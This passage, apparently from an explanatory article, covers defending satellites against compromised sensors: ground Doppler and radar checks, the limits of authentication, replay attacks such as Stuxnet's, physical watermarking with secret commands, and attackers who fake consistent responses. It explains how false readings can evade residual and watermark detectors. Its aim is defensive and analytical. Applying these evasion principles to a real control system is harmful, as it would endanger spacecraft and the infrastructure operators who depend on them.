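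This error grows with the square root of time, like the effect of random disturbances. The filter has to allow for such disturbances, so an attacker can imitate them. A cumulative-sum test limits the attacker in a similar way. A more accurate motion model would reduce the false movement that can go undetected, so gyroscopes are worth including if the attacker does not control them.

### Evidence from the ground

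Ground tracking provides measurements that malicious code aboard the spacecraft cannot rewrite. Radar measures the spacecraft's distance by timing an echo, and Doppler tracking measures its speed from the shift in a radio signal's frequency.

If a compromised GNSS receiver reports a position 1 kilometre ahead of the true one, the satellite will pass a ground station 0.13 seconds later than the reported position implies. If it passes directly overhead and transmits at 2.2 gigahertz, the received frequency falls by nearly 800 hertz every second around the closest approach. The received frequency will therefore differ from the expected one by about 100 hertz, which a ground station could easily measure. An error in the satellite's transmitter would usually shift the whole frequency curve up or down without changing when it falls fastest.

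A compromised transmitter could vary its frequency to imitate the false orbit. But the variation needed to fool one station would not match the false orbit at another station hundreds of kilometres away. Radar can also check the orbit, because its echo does not depend on the transmitter.

Neither method measures attitude accurately. Signal strength from a directional antenna may show that the satellite is pointing the wrong way, but with most antennas it would not reveal an error of a tenth of a degree. Ground tracking would therefore help little against three compromised star trackers until their error became large.

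A ground station can track the satellite only briefly and may have to wait hours for the next pass, so an error made just before a collision-avoidance manoeuvre may cause harm before anyone on the ground can check it. Any correction has to reach the spacecraft by radio, and malicious code in the flight computer could ignore it.

Designers also have to decide how much weight to give the ground measurement. In an ordinary vote, two compromised onboard receivers would outvote it. If the software always accepts the ground measurement, one good measurement can correct any number of compromised receivers, but a tracking error or a forged message from the ground would also override every uncompromised receiver.

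### What authentication adds

Fawzi and colleagues point out that a false reading can come from the sensor itself or from the link that carries it. Authentication protects only the link, so it can reduce the number of sensors whose readings an attacker can falsify, especially on an open bus, but it cannot detect sensors that are already compromised.

A compromised GNSS receiver can verify Galileo's signatures correctly and still report a false position. Even an uncompromised receiver cannot check the spacecraft's attitude if it has only one antenna.

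Pasqualetti and colleagues write that authentication and access control fail against authorised insiders. They cite the attack in 2000 on sewage controls in Maroochy Shire, Australia, which Fawzi and colleagues say released about a million litres of sewage.

### Replaying old readings

An attacker can produce realistic readings without a model of the spacecraft. In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine readings and plays them back later to hide what is happening. CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, an abstract of a talk by Bruno Sinopoli, compares this to intruders who replay old security-camera footage. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack on the centrifuges and replayed them in a loop.

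*Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems* demonstrates attacks in a laboratory on four connected water tanks controlled over a wireless network. On a satellite, an attacker could record the star trackers' readings while the satellite held still, then replay them while a compromised magnetic torquer slowly turned the satellite.

The residual test often works poorly against replayed sensor readings because they contain ordinary noise. Liu, Mo and Johansson explain in their survey, *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, that in many systems the chance of an alarm during a replay falls to the normal false-alarm rate as the estimator adjusts to the recording. In other systems, the mismatch between the expected and recorded readings grows, and the test almost certainly detects the replay.

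### Small secret commands

Mo and Sinopoli proposed a countermeasure in 2009. The controller adds a small random command to the normal one:

u(k) = u*(k) + Δu(k)

Here u* is the command the controller would otherwise send, and Δu is random and secret. Genuine readings should show the spacecraft responding to Δu. A recording shows the response to earlier random commands instead, so the residuals grow. Researchers now call this physical watermarking. It moves the spacecraft, unlike the cryptographic watermark in Xona's navigation signals.

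The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that, under replay, the average normalised innovation squared (NIS, the residual statistic from the first section) rises in proportion to the variance of the secret commands. It also reports that the control cost, a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands, rises in proportion to that variance. Designers therefore cannot improve detection by raising the variance without making the control worse.

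The table gives calculated figures for one axis of a satellite whose 8-arcsecond star tracker takes one reading a second. The estimator moves halfway towards each reading, the controller removes half the estimated error every second, and random disturbances typically turn the satellite by 5.7 arcseconds a second. Both tests use 100 readings and have a 1% false-alarm rate. The first test averages the NIS. The second multiplies each residual by the secret command that came just before it and sums the products.

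| Typical secret command | Typical pointing error | Replay detected by average NIS | Replay detected by comparison with the secret commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 arcseconds | 1% | Not possible |
| 2 arcseconds | 8.9 arcseconds | 3% | About 30% |
| 4 arcseconds | 9.8 arcseconds | 29% | About 85% |
| 8 arcseconds | 12.6 arcseconds | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Small secret commands are much more useful when the residuals are compared with them. With 4-arcsecond commands, this comparison detects most replays within 100 seconds, while the pointing error increases by 13%. The secret commands also make the commands sent to the wheels larger. If the control cost weights squared wheel commands twice as heavily as squared pointing errors, it rises by two-thirds.

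*Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) tests the principle in 1,000 simulated runs of 200 steps each. A measure of how far replay differs from normal operation fell to zero without secret commands but stayed above a minimum with them. Both that minimum and the control cost rose in proportion to the variance of the secret commands. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) still treats the design as a compromise, in which engineers choose the secret commands that best detect replay within a set limit on performance loss.

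The extra actuation may be acceptable for reaction wheels, which run on electricity, but thrusters use propellant. A 200-kilogram satellite with an exhaust speed of 2,200 metres a second uses about 0.9 grams in a firing that changes its speed by 1 centimetre a second. One such firing an hour would use about 40 kilograms in five years. Liu and colleagues mention a periodic scheme to reduce the control cost, but a short attack might fit between its test periods.

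### Attacks that preserve the response

Secret commands are much less useful against an attacker who alters live readings instead of replaying old ones. If a secret command turns the satellite by 4 arcseconds, the compromised star trackers can measure that turn and add a fixed error of 2 degrees to each reading. The reported orientation is then wrong by 2 degrees but still changes by the expected 4 arcseconds.

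The attacker does not need to know the secret command, because the false motion d in the earlier proof does not depend on u. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove this for linear systems in general. They conclude that, in the worst case, a monitor that injects secret signals can detect no more attacks than a monitor that only observes. Replay attacks are easier to detect because they are not the worst case.

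Other defences also try to change what a normal reading looks like. Liu and colleagues describe a scheme that passes each sensor's output through a secret filter, which the controller then reverses. This does not disturb the spacecraft and can reveal replayed data on the link between sensor and controller, but a compromised sensor could apply the filter to its false values. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues discuss a "moving target" approach that changes how the system behaves. On a satellite, this would not expose a fixed error in the reported orientation relative to the stars if the satellite responded to commands the same way whichever direction it faced.

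A useful test therefore needs a command whose effect depends on the true attitude. A command to a magnetic torquer meets this requirement, because the torque depends on the direction of the Earth's field relative to the satellite. The following figures are calculated for a small satellite with a moment of inertia of 0.05 kg m².

A 20-second magnetic pulse that applies a torque of 6 millionths of a newton-metre changes the satellite's turning rate by about 0.14 degrees a second. If the attitude estimate is wrong by 30 degrees, the predicted change in turning rate could differ from the real one by about 0.07 degrees a second. A fairly cheap gyroscope could measure that difference, because comparing readings from before and after the pulse cancels any constant bias. The test would turn the satellite by about 1.4 degrees, which would interrupt most observations. It would also fail to detect an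 attitude error that is a rotation around the magnetic field direction.

### When the attacker sees the commands

The magnetic test fails if the attacker controls the gyroscopes and sees the command. Malicious code can then calculate the expected response from the false attitude and report it. On an open bus, the code may be able to read the command as soon as the controller sends it.

*Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, 2016) proves the corresponding result for replay. If the attacker knows the secret signal exactly, the false readings can include the right response, and the residuals soon return to their normal distribution. Any error in the attacker's estimate leaves a mismatch that the detector might flag.

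Rubio-Hernán and colleagues propose using several secret signals. They report that this detects the attackers they consider, who learn how the system responds by observing it. An attacker who already has an accurate model of the spacecraft and sees every command can still fake the correct response. This follows from the proof about consistent false motion, because a healthy spacecraft could have produced the same readings and commands.

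Keeping the secret out of the command message is a better defence. In *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, Satchidanandan and Kumar have the actuator add the random signal itself, without revealing it to the sensor. They state that a malicious sensor then cannot cause significant distortion without being detected. This guarantee probably protects a satellite's attitude less than it appears to, because a small false step hidden in the noise persists.

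A satellite could apply the same principle to the magnetic test. The torquer's electronics would select the pulse and reveal it only after the computer had recorded the gyroscope readings, much as Galileo reveals its keys after sending its messages. The attacker could still work out part of the pulse from the real turn measured by the compromised gyroscopes. But the part of the pulse along the Earth's true magnetic field produces no torque, so the attacker could not infer it from those measurements. If the attitude estimate was wrong, the software would predict that this part of the pulse should turn the satellite, and the attacker would not know how large a turn to report.

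A compromised magnetometer could reveal the secret to the attacker, because it would measure the torquer's magnetic field. The designers would have to keep the torquer out of the magnetometer's range or switch the magnetometer off during the test. An attacker who also controlled the torquer's electronics or the computer that compared the results could make the test pass.
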